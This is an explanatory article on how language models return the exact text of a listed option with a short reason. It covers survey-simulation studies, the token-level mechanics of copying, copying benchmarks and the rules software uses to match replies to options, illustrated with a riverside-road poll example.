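# Exact-text answer selection by language models and the short reasons they give with it

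## What the model is asked to return

In exact-text selection, the prompt writer gives a language model a closed question and a list of permitted answers. The model has to return one of those answers character for character, rather than a letter that stands for it or a paraphrase. Many prompts also call for a short reason. Researchers use this format to simulate opinion polls, label data and probe the values that models express, mainly because a program can then sort thousands of replies that would take people too long to read.

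Suppose a researcher puts this question to a model: "Should the city close the riverside road to cars at weekends?" The prompt lists four options:

- Close it every weekend
- Close it on summer weekends only
- Keep it open, but lower the speed limit
- Keep it open

The reply has to be a JSON object. JSON is a plain-text notation that pairs each value with a name, and here there are two pairs: "reasoning", with a reason of at most 200 characters, and "answer", with the exact text of one option. A good reply looks like this:

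```json
{
  "reasoning": "Walkers crowd the riverside in summer and few come in winter, so a seasonal closure brings most of the benefit.",
  "answer": "Close it on summer weekends only"
}
```

Now suppose the model keeps that reason but paraphrases the option:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "Walkers crowd the riverside in summer and few come in winter, so a seasonal closure brings most of the benefit.",
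  "answer": "Close it at weekends in summer"
}
```

Any human reader knows which option this means. A program that compares strings finds no match.

A copying error is a smaller slip with the same result:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "Drivers need the road all year, but slower traffic would make it safer for people on foot.",
  "answer": "Keep it open but lower the speed limit"
}
```

The comma after "open" has gone, one character out of 39. The last bad reply is the awkward one, because the software accepts it without complaint:

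```json
{
  "reasoning": "The detour is long and the shops depend on weekend drivers, so lower speeds are the better way to protect walkers.",
  "answer": "Close it every weekend"
}
```

The answer is a perfect copy of a listed option, and the reason argues for a different one.

### How the reply comes about

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and it writes out its chosen option one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes the probabilities for the next token.

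In the riverside question, the model has to choose between the options at only three points. The answer starts with "Close" or "Keep". After "Close it" comes "every" or "on". After "Keep it open" comes either a comma or the quotation mark that ends the field. (The exact division into tokens varies from model to model.) The model copies the rest, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it copies exactly. The researcher can add that guarantee with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a reply must contain. One kind of schema entry, the enum, lists the only strings a field may hold, and the software can then block every token that would produce any other string.

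Each token depends on the text before it, so the reason can influence the answer only if its field comes first. Reasoning written before an answer is called chain of thought, and a "reasoning" field placed first is a chain of thought limited to 200 characters.

Many recent models first produce hidden reasoning, a longer chain of thought that is left out of the formatted reply. The model may then have settled on an option before it starts writing the JSON object. The reason still comes before the answer in the object, but it may be closer to a summary or an after-the-fact justification.

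### Who uses the format

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software tool for giving questionnaires to models. The paper lists existing work that tests models for political bias, personality and psychometric profiles, or uses them to produce synthetic survey answers and annotate data. The tool can make a model return exactly one of the listed options, in JSON or with reasoning if the user wants it.

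Survey simulation is the closest parallel to the riverside reply. Much human survey data consists of choices from fixed lists, so simulated respondents have to choose from the same lists for their answers to be comparable. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) generated 32 million simulated answers using ten models and eight ways of eliciting a choice. For the 2016 American election, the model received a first-person description of a real respondent (race, ideology, party, age, state and so on) that stopped where the respondent would name the candidate, and the model had to predict the candidate.

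In the Restricted Reasoning variant, the model must first reason about the options and then return a JSON object with a reasoning field followed by one valid option. Some runs gave the options as full text, such as "Clinton", "Trump" and "Non-voter", and others used letters. A separate schema for each question restricted the answer to the listed options. The only real difference from the riverside format is that the reasoning field may hold any string, of any length.

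In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models the demographic profiles of 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, and asked for each person's answers to 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. They instructed the model to choose exactly one label from a list, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and to add an explanation "leading to your choice". But the response format puts the label before the explanation, even in their chain-of-thought template, which includes an instruction to reason step by step before selecting an answer. A model that follows the format exactly and has no hidden reasoning therefore selects a label before it writes any explanation.

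*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to improve on voting, has the clearest need for exact text. It aims to condense the free-form opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy into five statements that represent them proportionally. The procedure requires a rating of how well any new statement would suit any participant. Since the researchers can't go back to all 100 people for each new statement, a model predicts the rating (GPT-4o in the revised version of the paper).

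The prompt describes the model as a text-completion system that helps someone fill in a survey. The prompt then gives the participant's own written answers, the participant's ratings of example statements with an explanation for each, and finally the new statement. The response "must exactly equal" one of seven options, from "0 = very poorly" to "6 = exceptionally".

Although the wording is strict, the software needs only the first token of the answer, because each option starts with a different digit. Fish and colleagues read off the probabilities of the digits 0 to 6 and compute the average rating they imply. In an invented example where the model gives 10% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the prediction is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. Averaging produces fewer ties than a single pick, which helps when the procedure has to rank participants by how much they like a statement.

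The predictions were decent, with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers tested them on 500 cases, holding back one of each participant's five example statements at a time. Fish and colleagues also don't ask the model to explain the predicted rating. People wrote the explanations in the prompt, which serve as evidence about those people.

The same trick would fail on the riverside question, where the first token "Close" fits two options and "Keep" fits the other two.

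Another prompt in the same project depends more heavily on exact text. It gives the model a list of views and asks it to rate how well each one fits a participant. The model returns a JSON object with the views as keys and the ratings as values, and is told to copy the "EXACT wording" of each view with no changes. This is probably because a program that looks up a rating by the original wording will not find it if the model has changed the wording.

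Questionnaires about a model's own values tend to require less text. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard psychological instrument, with answers given as numbers from 1 to 6. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model compares two states of the world and either replies with only "A" or "B" or reasons freely and ends with a line that names the letter. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) gathers instructions for psychometric tests of models, including one that forbids any text, punctuation or explanation besides the answer. Some survey simulations also require little text. The prompt in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) requires a choice and a probability for every option, and forbids an explanation.

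Prompts that do ask for a reason usually specify its length only loosely. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), another study of models' own values, sets a minimum of ten characters, presumably to stop the model from leaving the field empty. *BALAR* (2026), which does not involve a survey, makes the tightest request. It has a model judge how well a puzzle host's yes-or-no response fits each listed answer to a multiple-choice question. The model gives a "short one-sentence" reason, followed by one of the labels "likely", "neutral" and "unlikely". None of these prompts sets a maximum number of characters for the reason. Exact text, a written reason and a hard limit are each easy to find in real use, but the combination of all three is less common, so much of the evidence about it has to come from similar prompts.

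### Three questions about one reply

A researcher can ask whether the string in a reply is valid, whether it is the option the model favoured, and whether the reason explains the choice. People often treat these as one question, although a yes to one is little evidence of a yes to the others.

Validity is the easy property to check, since a program needs only the list of options and a matching rule. But the rule needs to be stated. Ahnert and colleagues count a reply as invalid when it contains none of the options, so a full sentence containing the option "Close it every weekend" would pass under their rule but fail under strict equality.

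Whether the model favoured the option is harder to establish, partly because "favoured" needs a definition. A workable one is that the model would keep choosing the option however the list was ordered, labelled or laid out. A single reply cannot show this. Ahnert and colleagues presented the same options in four ways, as full text or under letters, each in original or reversed order. They measured how often the choices agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Under a method that restricts the model to the listed options, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size) scored 0.74, while models with 1 to 3 billion scored 0.18. So the small models could return an option's exact text even when their choice depended largely on how the list was presented. These models were predicting other people's answers, and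 a model's own answer about a road might be more or less consistent.

A model may also have no favoured option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also reply that the two were equal or that it depends, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced choice would have produced a winner in every comparison.

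When Mahajan and colleagues set aside neutral replies such as "it depends", the value rankings built from the remaining replies matched the models' choices in concrete dilemmas much better. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that a good share of the forced answers had been noise, though some neutral replies surely hide a real leaning, since developers train models to avoid taking sides. The riverside list has no "it depends" either, so a model with no view on the matter will still return one of the four strings.

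Faithfulness is the usual term for how well a stated reason reflects what produced the choice. When the reason given was in favor of lower speeds but the answer was to close the road, something went wrong, though we can't tell whether the fault lay in the reason or in the answer. A reason that fits its answer is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because a fluent writer can produce a fitting reason for almost any answer.

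In one reply that Yu and colleagues print, the model answers as a married, non-religious professional from Western Europe, born in the 1950s. Asked whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, it disagrees, and one reason it gives is "I grew up with working parents". The attributes printed for this man don't mention his parents' jobs. The model seems to have made up this detail about his childhood, so the detail is unlikely to be what produced the answer.

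Yu and colleagues nonetheless treat such explanations as evidence of how the models work, and conclude that the models leave some of the demographic information, such as sex, out of their reasoning. They may well be right, but that follows only if the written reasons accurately report what influenced the answer. A respondent's sex could affect a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

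## How models copy an option and where the copy goes wrong

A model has no copy-and-paste command, so after settling on an option it has to write the text out token by token. Most of these steps are easy, but the hard ones tend to come at particular places that a researcher can often spot in a list of options before running anything.

### Finding the place in the prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each position in a text can use information from earlier positions. Attention heads fetch this information, and two kinds are enough for simple copying. A previous-token head records, at every position, which token came just before it. An induction head then finds an earlier position whose record matches the token the model has just written, and makes the token at that position more likely to come next.

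Suppose the model has written "Close it on summer". In the prompt's list of options, the model has stored with the token "weekends" the fact that "summer" came before it. The induction head finds it, and "weekends" becomes the likely next token. The same search after "weekends" finds "only", and so on until the option ends.

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether models depend on induction heads to copy text. When they disabled these heads, copying of sequences with no repeated tokens collapsed. Disabling a different family of heads, which look up the token before a match instead of the one after it, barely affected forward copying but ruined copying in reverse order. So models do seem to rely on induction heads for ordinary copying, at least when the text has no repeats.

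Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, call this kind of procedure context-based because the model finds its place by recognising the surrounding text. The alternative is position-based copying, in which the model writes the fourth token of the copy, for example, by fetching the fourth token of the original.

Copying by position is awkward for a transformer, although it sounds simpler. In the riverside reply, the reasoning field comes between the list and the answer. A reason might take 60 characters in one reply and 200 in the next, so the distance back to the token the model needs varies. Most current models encode positions as relative distances, which makes it easy to look 12 tokens back but hard to find the same place in the original when the distance changes. Wen and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer with this sort of encoding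 cannot copy every string of zeros and ones, even when the strings have at most five symbols. Two layers are enough in principle, and real models have dozens, so they could copy by position, but training doesn't seem to fully teach them to.

Wen and colleagues think that models learn a mixture of the two methods. Small transformers that they trained only on evenly random strings of zeros and ones copied such strings perfectly, but did badly when one symbol was much more common than the other. A context-based copier should fail this way, because lopsided strings contain more repeats. In another small model, they found signs of both methods. Some attention went to the markers before and after the string, which a model would need to keep track of position, and some went to places with similar local text. The claim that large commercial models also mix the methods is still a conjecture, based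 on the kinds of string those models get wrong.

Context-based copying works as long as the context matches only one earlier place in the text. In the riverside prompt, a few words might match more than one. The word "weekends" appears at the end of the question, followed by a question mark, and in an option, followed by "only". "Summer" appears in that same option and in the reason the model has just written, so the model's own reason can also mislead the search. These repeats are harmless for a model that matches on two tokens instead of one, since "summer weekends" occurs only once.

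"Keep it open" is harder to copy because it is both a whole option and the beginning of another. After writing these three words, a model can match its context back to the start of the answer and still find two matching places in the list, one followed by a comma and the other by the end of the line. Copying by position would avoid this problem because it follows a single line of the list from the start. A model that copies by context has to use something else to choose whether to stop or continue, such as the reason it just wrote.

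### The source margin

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, use these scores to measure how close a call each copied token was. They define the source margin as

source margin = (logit of the next token in the original) − (highest logit of any other token)

If one token's logit is higher than another's by m, the first token is e^m times as probable. A source margin of 5 makes the correct token about 148 times as probable as its strongest rival, while a margin of 0.2 makes it only 1.22 times as probable.

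Zhang and colleagues measured margins in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while the margins for errors clustered around zero. A margin slightly below zero in the middle of the span is enough to produce a wrong token. In one failure they traced, the model was copying a long random key and wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv". The margin had dipped just below zero at that token, and every neighbouring token was correct.

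The copy stops early if a token that ends the text scores highest. One model, asked for a complete laboratory procedure from a scientific article, stopped after the first sentence because the margin was negative at "Control", the first word of the next sentence. In an overrun, the span should end, but the next token of the original still scores slightly higher than any alternative, so the model keeps copying into text that nobody requested.

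The third riverside option is "Keep it open, but lower the speed limit". Suppose the model has written "Keep it open" and gives the comma a logit of 14.2, the closing quotation mark 14.0 and the word "but" 12.9 (these numbers are invented). The comma is correct and leads by 0.2. If the software always picks the most probable token, it picks the comma and the rest of the option follows. If it draws at random, it picks the comma in only about 55% of the cases where it picks either the comma or the quotation mark. If it picks "but", the result is the missing-comma reply, "Keep it open but lower the speed limit".

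If a model stops too early while copying "Keep it open, but lower the speed limit", it can leave "Keep it open", which is a perfect copy of a different option. No matching rule can catch this error, whereas stopping early in a contract leaves a visibly broken clause. Copying too much can also produce the wrong option. If the model should have stopped at "Keep it open" but writes a comma, it will almost certainly continue with "but lower the speed limit", because only one place in the prompt matches from that point.

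The model chooses between the two options at the end of "Keep it open", so stopping there is not an error if nothing earlier had settled the choice. If the reason supported lower speeds but the answer is "Keep it open", the model may have stopped too early, though a single reply can't confirm this. The model can produce the closing quotation mark for reasons unrelated to traffic, since "Keep it open" is a complete sentence and training text contains many short answers that end where a sentence is complete. A prompt writer can avoid the problem by rewording the longer option as "Lower the speed limit, but keep it open", so that the two options differ from the first word.

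Zhang and colleagues found that tipping close calls toward the original text by a fixed amount did little to repair Qwen3-8B's copies. They added 1 to the margin once the model was at least five tokens into a copy, and the share of exact copies on three realistic tasks rose only from 58.0% to 59.5%. The margin can be the same at a dip in the middle of a span as at the true end, so a fixed bonus that prevents early stops also encourages overruns. They also trained a correction on the model's internal state, which could therefore favour either continuing or stopping, and it reached 72.9%.

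### Exact copying in the CopyGen benchmark

That trained correction is part of CopyGen, an add-on that takes over while a model is copying. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to go with it, which scores a reply as correct only if the whole output matches the expected text. They forgive blank lines and spaces at the ends, and some differences of spacing in code. The benchmark has four tasks:

- Contracts: extract the clauses with given headings from a company filing and return them as a JSON object (141 test items).
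- Literature: return the passage of a research article that starts with given words and contains a given detail (145 items).
- Code: explain a block of Python briefly, then reproduce it (229 items).
- Random strings: copy a synthetic security key (250 items).

The table shows the percentage of exact matches without CopyGen. "Tuned" means the researchers first trained the model on at least several hundred examples of the task.

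| Model | Contracts | Literature | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 90.1 | 84.8 | 97.4 | 56.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 | 94.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 | 49.9 |
| Ministral-8B, tuned | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
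| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.5 |

Copying is probably not the main reason DeepSeek scores only 56% on the contracts. The same model copies 99.2% of the random keys, where one wrong character counts as a failure and the meaning of the text offers no help. Zhang and colleagues instead cite the 56% as a sign that exact copying is still hard for the strongest models.

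The contract task also tests whether the model finds the right clause, includes the heading and number, and formats the JSON as expected. The printed example asks for four clauses at once, and an error in any of them fails the whole reply. In one of those clauses, a stray document number interrupts a sentence. The expected answer keeps that number, so a model that removes it gets no credit.

The tuning results support the same conclusion. Tuning on 658 examples raised Qwen3-4B's score on contracts from 5.7% to 90.1%. The model seems to have learned what the task required more than how to copy. On random strings, tuning on 2,250 examples raised its score only from 53.6% to 56.0%. This small model seems to have trouble with the copying there, and adding CopyGen to the tuned version raised the score to 90.4%.

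The random strings are probably the fairer comparison for exact-text selection in one respect, because the prompt makes clear what to copy. In the riverside task, the model has to choose what to copy, but the options are short and each is on its own line.

CopyGen would do little for the riverside question, because it acts only when at least the last five tokens of the output also appear together in the source. "Keep it open" ends before five tokens have matched, and in the other options the model has by then passed every point where it had to choose between continuations. When CopyGen does act, it proposes a stretch of source text, checks it token by token with the trained correction, and keeps everything up to the first token that fails. For the three small models without tuning, this raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3%.

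### Long and repetitive strings

Two studies from 2026 test the context-based method under conditions that help it as little as possible. In June, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. One test uses strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, made from only two different symbols. The researchers start with one symbol and, in each round, write the string, a random symbol, and the string again, so "0" might become "010" and then "0100010". After ten rounds the string has 2,047 symbols, and nearly every stretch of it also occurs elsewhere in the string.

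All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Their accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

In a second test, which is closer to office work, the models had to turn a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list without changing any values. The values came from waves that repeat every 2 to 10 numbers, so a list of 500 goes through the same cycle at least 50 times. The models often failed this test too, even though the scoring ignored formatting and compared only the numbers.

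Length alone could explain some of this, so Wen and colleagues also held the length at 1,000 symbols and varied the repetition. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. With blocks of four, a 2% chance of flipping leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, and a 20% chance leaves about 41%. The three models in this test (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus) copied the damaged strings better than the regular ones, though a person copying by hand might well find the regular ones easier.

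Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found the same contrast with letters. They gave several frontier models strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random lowercase letters almost flawlessly but often made mistakes on strings with long runs of one letter. When asked to copy a single letter repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 wrote far too many in one reply, too few in another, and nothing in a third. It returned nothing for 69 of its 250 single-letter strings and for none of the random ones. The scoring allowed for quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases, so formatting doesn't explain these failures.

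The difference depends on how long a stretch of context must be before it is unique. There are 17,576 possible sequences of three lowercase letters, so most of them occur once or not at all in a random string of 3,000 letters. There are only 256 possible sequences of eight zeros and ones, so each occurs about eight times in a random string of 2,000 symbols. In a run of a single repeated letter, every context is the same except near the ends. These examples ignore how the tokenizer groups characters.

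The main difficulty is then stopping at the right point. One common tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 identical tokens, and the model has to stop after the 75th, though nothing in the nearby text marks that point. Guo and colleagues prove that, for certain transformers with limited numerical precision and a weak form of position encoding, adding one more identical token to a long enough run leaves the logits exactly unchanged. If such a model correctly writes the last letter, its logits stay the same, so it writes another and keeps repeating it. The proof doesn't cover the encoding that most current models use, but in the team's experiments, small models with that encoding also did badly on long runs of one letter.

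Models copy ordinary text much more accurately. Veitsman and colleagues had Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters copy spans from research papers dated April 2025, after the models were released, and found no errors. This was a check on their prompts, not a main experiment, so it deserves less weight than the larger tests. It is still consistent with the other findings, since scientific prose seldom repeats itself for long.

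It fits less well with the literature column in the table, where untuned models with similar or greater ability copied only 41% to 80% of passages from research articles. The most likely explanation is that the CopyGen task requires the model to work out where the passage ends. Errors in the expected answers may also have lowered the scores. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the expected answer leaves out a citation number that appears in the source, so a perfect copy would have counted as an error. It's unclear how many other items have this flaw.

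When Veitsman and colleagues switched to about 500 tokens of Lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text, small errors appeared. They looked only at copies of roughly the right length and found that almost all departures from the original came right after a token that has more than one continuation in the passage. Some of these errors grew into long insertions, after which the model never returned to the original text. This agrees with the context-based account, but the evidence is weaker if a large share of the tokens had several continuations. That may be the case, because Lorem ipsum uses a small stock of words.

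Their most relevant test for short options used strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. The models copied forward almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. The same models did poorly when asked which character follows the first or last occurrence of a repeated character. "Keep it open" requires something like this second skill at one token, though the riverside model has more information to use, because its options have meaning and its reason may favour one of them.

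### From long spans to short options

Most of these failures involve hundreds or thousands of tokens, while an option has perhaps a dozen. If a model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.9%, and errors are independent, it will copy a 12-token option without error 98.8% of the time (0.999^12) and a 200-token passage 82% of the time (0.999^200).

The per-token accuracy of 99.9% is only for illustration and is probably too low for a strong model on varied text. At that rate, a model would copy a 400-token key without error 67% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 99.2% on keys that run to hundreds of characters.

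The bigger problem is the assumption that every token carries the same risk. If 11 of the 12 tokens each have a 99.99% chance of being right and the one at a fork has a 97% chance, the whole option is copied correctly 96.9% of the time, and nearly all of the risk comes from the fork. Shortening the option helps little if the fork remains. Giving each option a different beginning should help more, because the model then chooses at the first token and copies unambiguous text from there, but none of the four studies tests this on lists of options.

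Random sampling adds some risk of copying errors, but maybe not much. Zhang and colleagues repeated three of their tasks with Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.7, which sometimes picks a less probable token but still excluded the least likely ones. The exact-match rates stayed within about one and a half points of the rates without sampling. Small margins between the most probable token and the next must be fairly rare in such texts, because sampling would otherwise have caused more errors.

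### When the model rewords the option

A paraphrase can look like a bad copy, but it usually has a different cause. The model has chosen the meaning of an option and then expresses it in words that suit the sentence, the speaker or the language. Several kinds of change are easy to imagine for the riverside list:

- The person or tense changes. "Keep it open" becomes "I'd keep it open", especially when the prompt tells the model to answer as a particular resident.
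- A qualifier creeps in, as in "Keep it open for now".
- The model corrects a mistake. If the list contains "Close it on sumer weekends only", the answer may say "summer".
- The model translates. With a German question and English options, "Keep it open" may come back as "Offen lassen".

Some of these changes, such as repairing a typo or answering in the user's language, are what people want from an assistant in almost any other setting, and developers train models to be helpful in this way. In exact-text selection, however, the model must keep the typo, just as it must keep the stray document number in the contract example.

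The source margin helps to explain how a single token can turn a copy into a paraphrase. In the list, "Close it" is followed only by "every" or "on", but in ordinary English it can also be followed by "at", "during" or "only". If the model picks "at", the answer no longer matches any line of the list, and the induction heads have little left to match. The model then probably continues as it would in any sentence, producing something like "Close it at weekends in summer". The probability of choosing a given option is therefore spread over several wordings, only one of which is valid.

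The two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to tell apart. The missing-comma reply counts as a copying error, but many writers would leave out that comma, so the cause may be the same habit of fluent writing that produces paraphrases. American spelling and curly quotation marks are hard to classify for the same reason.

The wording of instructions should affect paraphrasing more than copying slips, since a model can only follow a request for exact text if the request is clear. There is some indirect evidence that wording matters. Zhang and colleagues reworded their instructions in two ways without changing the task. On the literature passages, Qwen3-8B's rate of exact matches was 77.2% with the original instructions, 77.9% with one rewording and 55.9% with the other. On code, it was 80.4% originally and 71.2% and 89.5% with the rewordings. Some of this variation may reflect confusion about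 where a passage ends, however, because the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

None of the four studies measures how often models paraphrase or miscopy an option of a few words. Zhang and colleagues say paraphrase is outside the scope of their benchmark, and their scores count a reworded clause and a missing comma as the same failure. Veitsman and colleagues used short, meaningless strings, which can't be paraphrased.

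Even a low rate of rewording could distort a survey, because some options are easier to reword than others. "Close it on summer weekends only" has more natural equivalents than "Close it every weekend". In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 40 choose the summer closure and 60 choose the closure every weekend, and the model rewords the option in a tenth of the summer replies and none of the others. If the software discards those four replies instead of matching them more tolerantly, measured support for the summer closure falls from 40% to 37.5%.

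## Matching the reply to an option

Software has to assign each reply to one of the listed options or mark it invalid. A strict matching rule discards replies that any person could understand, while a lenient one sometimes records an option the model didn't choose. Wrong assignments are harder to notice than discarded replies, because discarded replies add to the count of invalid replies, while misassigned ones look like ordinary data.

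### Comparing characters

The reply "Keep it open but lower the speed limit." differs from the third riverside option by two characters, a missing comma and an extra full stop, so exact comparison rejects it. It would also reject an otherwise perfect copy with a stray space at the end. But it almost never records the wrong option, except when a copy stops early and the shortened text matches another option.

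Normalisation rewrites the reply and the options in a standard form before comparing them. It typically lower-cases the letters, collapses repeated spaces, straightens curly quotation marks and removes punctuation. Another step makes the character encoding consistent, because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a numeric code, can encode the same visible text in two ways. For example, an "é" may be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. After normalisation, the reply and the third option both read "keep it open but lower the speed limit", so the rule finds the right option.

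Normalising does not help when the reply changes a word, and it does harm when it removes a difference that matters. Removing punctuation makes "-5%" and "5%" identical, and lower-casing does the same to "US" and "us". The researcher can check for this in advance by normalising the list and looking for options that have become identical. The riverside options remain distinct after normalising.

Substring search looks for an option anywhere in the reply, so it can match wordy answers such as "My answer is: Keep it open". But in the missing-comma reply, a naive search misses the third option and finds the fourth, "Keep it open", so the software records a vote for leaving the speed limit alone. Even an exact copy of the third option contains the fourth, so a program that stops at the first match may return either one, depending on which it checks first.

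Normalising and then checking the longest options first fixes both problems. Negation is still a problem because "Don't close it every weekend" contains a complete option but means the opposite.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The missing-comma reply is 2 edits from the third option and 27 from the fourth, so choosing the nearest option works. This rule can also match replies with changed spelling, which normalisation does not correct.

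Edit distance does badly on paraphrases. "Close it at weekends in summer" is 17 edits from "Close it on summer weekends only" but 16 from "Close it every weekend", so the nearest option is the wrong one. With the labels "likely", "neutral" and "unlikely", the reply "not likely" is 4 edits from both "likely" and "unlikely". Capping the number of edits prevents many of these mistakes. With a cap of three, the missing-comma reply would still match, but the paraphrase would be marked invalid.

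### Comparing words

Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, tested a rule that compares words instead of characters. It calculates what share of each option's words appear in the reply and picks the option with the highest share. If no words match or two options tie, the reply is counted as invalid.

This rule matches the summer paraphrase correctly, because the reply contains four of the six words in the summer option and only two of the four in "Close it every weekend". The missing-comma reply, however, contains all eight words of the third option and all three words of the fourth, so the two options tie and the reply is invalid. A perfect copy of the third option would also tie, although the paper mentions further heuristics that may resolve such cases.

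The table shows what each rule returns for three replies. The last reply chooses no option, so "no match" is the correct result for it.

| Matching rule | "Keep it open but lower the speed limit." | "Close it at weekends in summer" | "Don't close it every weekend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | No match | No match | No match |
| Normalisation | Right option | No match | No match |
| Substring, text as written | Wrong: "Keep it open" | No match | No match |
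| Substring, normalised, longest first | Right option | No match | Wrong: "Close it every weekend" |
| Nearest by edit distance, no cap | Right option | Wrong: "Close it every weekend" | Wrong: "Close it every weekend" |
| Word overlap | No match (tie) | Right option | Wrong: "Close it every weekend" |

An easy safeguard is to run the matching rule on the exact text of every option before collecting data. If it doesn't match each option's text to that option, it is unsuitable for that list.

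Stroligo and colleagues compared their word-overlap rule with four versions of a small trained classifier. They gathered about 2,000 replies to a psychological questionnaire with five-point scales, a set of school science questions, and a set of harder exam questions with 2 to 10 options. Human annotators assigned each reply to an option or to none. The rule matched their assignments on 96% of the questionnaire replies, 90% of the science replies and 74% of the exam replies. The classifiers matched 88–90%, 83–88% and 60–65%, even though they were trained on more than 30,000 examples.

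Some of this advantage comes from how the annotators labelled the replies. They counted a paraphrase as no answer unless it came with the option's number or letter, so a classifier that correctly matched a paraphrase to its option would be marked wrong. But the researchers used the test replies themselves to choose a cut-off for three of the four classifiers, which should have helped those three. The classifiers were also all tiny by current standards, with about 125 million parameters, so the result is little evidence of how well a large language model would match replies to options.

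The 26% error rate on the exam questions is probably an underestimate for raw replies. The researchers had already dropped 126 of roughly 600 replies because the annotators disagreed about them.

### Using a second model

A language model can match a reply to an option by meaning. It is probably the only method here that could match "Offen lassen" to "Keep it open". It can also make mistakes that a string comparison would not make.

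In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 5,700 exam questions under four kinds of prompt. Four people read a balanced sample of 1,000 replies and recorded which letter the model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. The researchers compared these labels with the answers extracted by 18 search patterns for phrases such as "The correct answer is B", and by xFinder, a pair of models that other researchers had trained for this task.

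The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Agreement with human labels | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format | Worked examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
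| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Another human | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

First-token scoring, which ignores the written reply, averaged 86.4 on the three prompts that allowed it. The prompt mattered at least as much as the extraction method. Even the search patterns came within a point of human agreement when the prompt required a format such as "Answer: B". Every automatic method did worse when the models reasoned freely first.

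These figures are for letters and may not apply to option text. One of the 18 patterns accepts any capital letter after "Answer: ". Applied to the riverside question, it would match the "C" in "Answer: Close it every weekend" and select the third option, which keeps the road open.

When xFinder disagreed with the human annotators, it had usually assigned an option to a reply they considered invalid. Molfese and colleagues tested this weakness with 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the final answer named another, and 1,000 that argued for several options at once. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second as invalid. The smaller model marked less than 1% of either set as invalid.

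Whether a contradictory reply is invalid depends on what the researcher wants to know. A poll could reasonably count the riverside reply that gives a reason for lower speeds but selects "Close it every weekend". A study of faithfulness needs to keep that reply, because such a study measures this kind of mismatch.

Molfese and colleagues also found that xFinder sometimes answers the exam question itself. They wrote replies that settled on no option and gave them to the extractor along with the question. On one set of science questions, the larger xFinder model assigned an option to up to 67.6% of these replies, and 82.3% of those assignments matched the answer key. Random guesses among four options would match about 25% of the time. The smaller model also assigned options to many of the replies, but on that set its choices matched the key only about as often as random guesses would.

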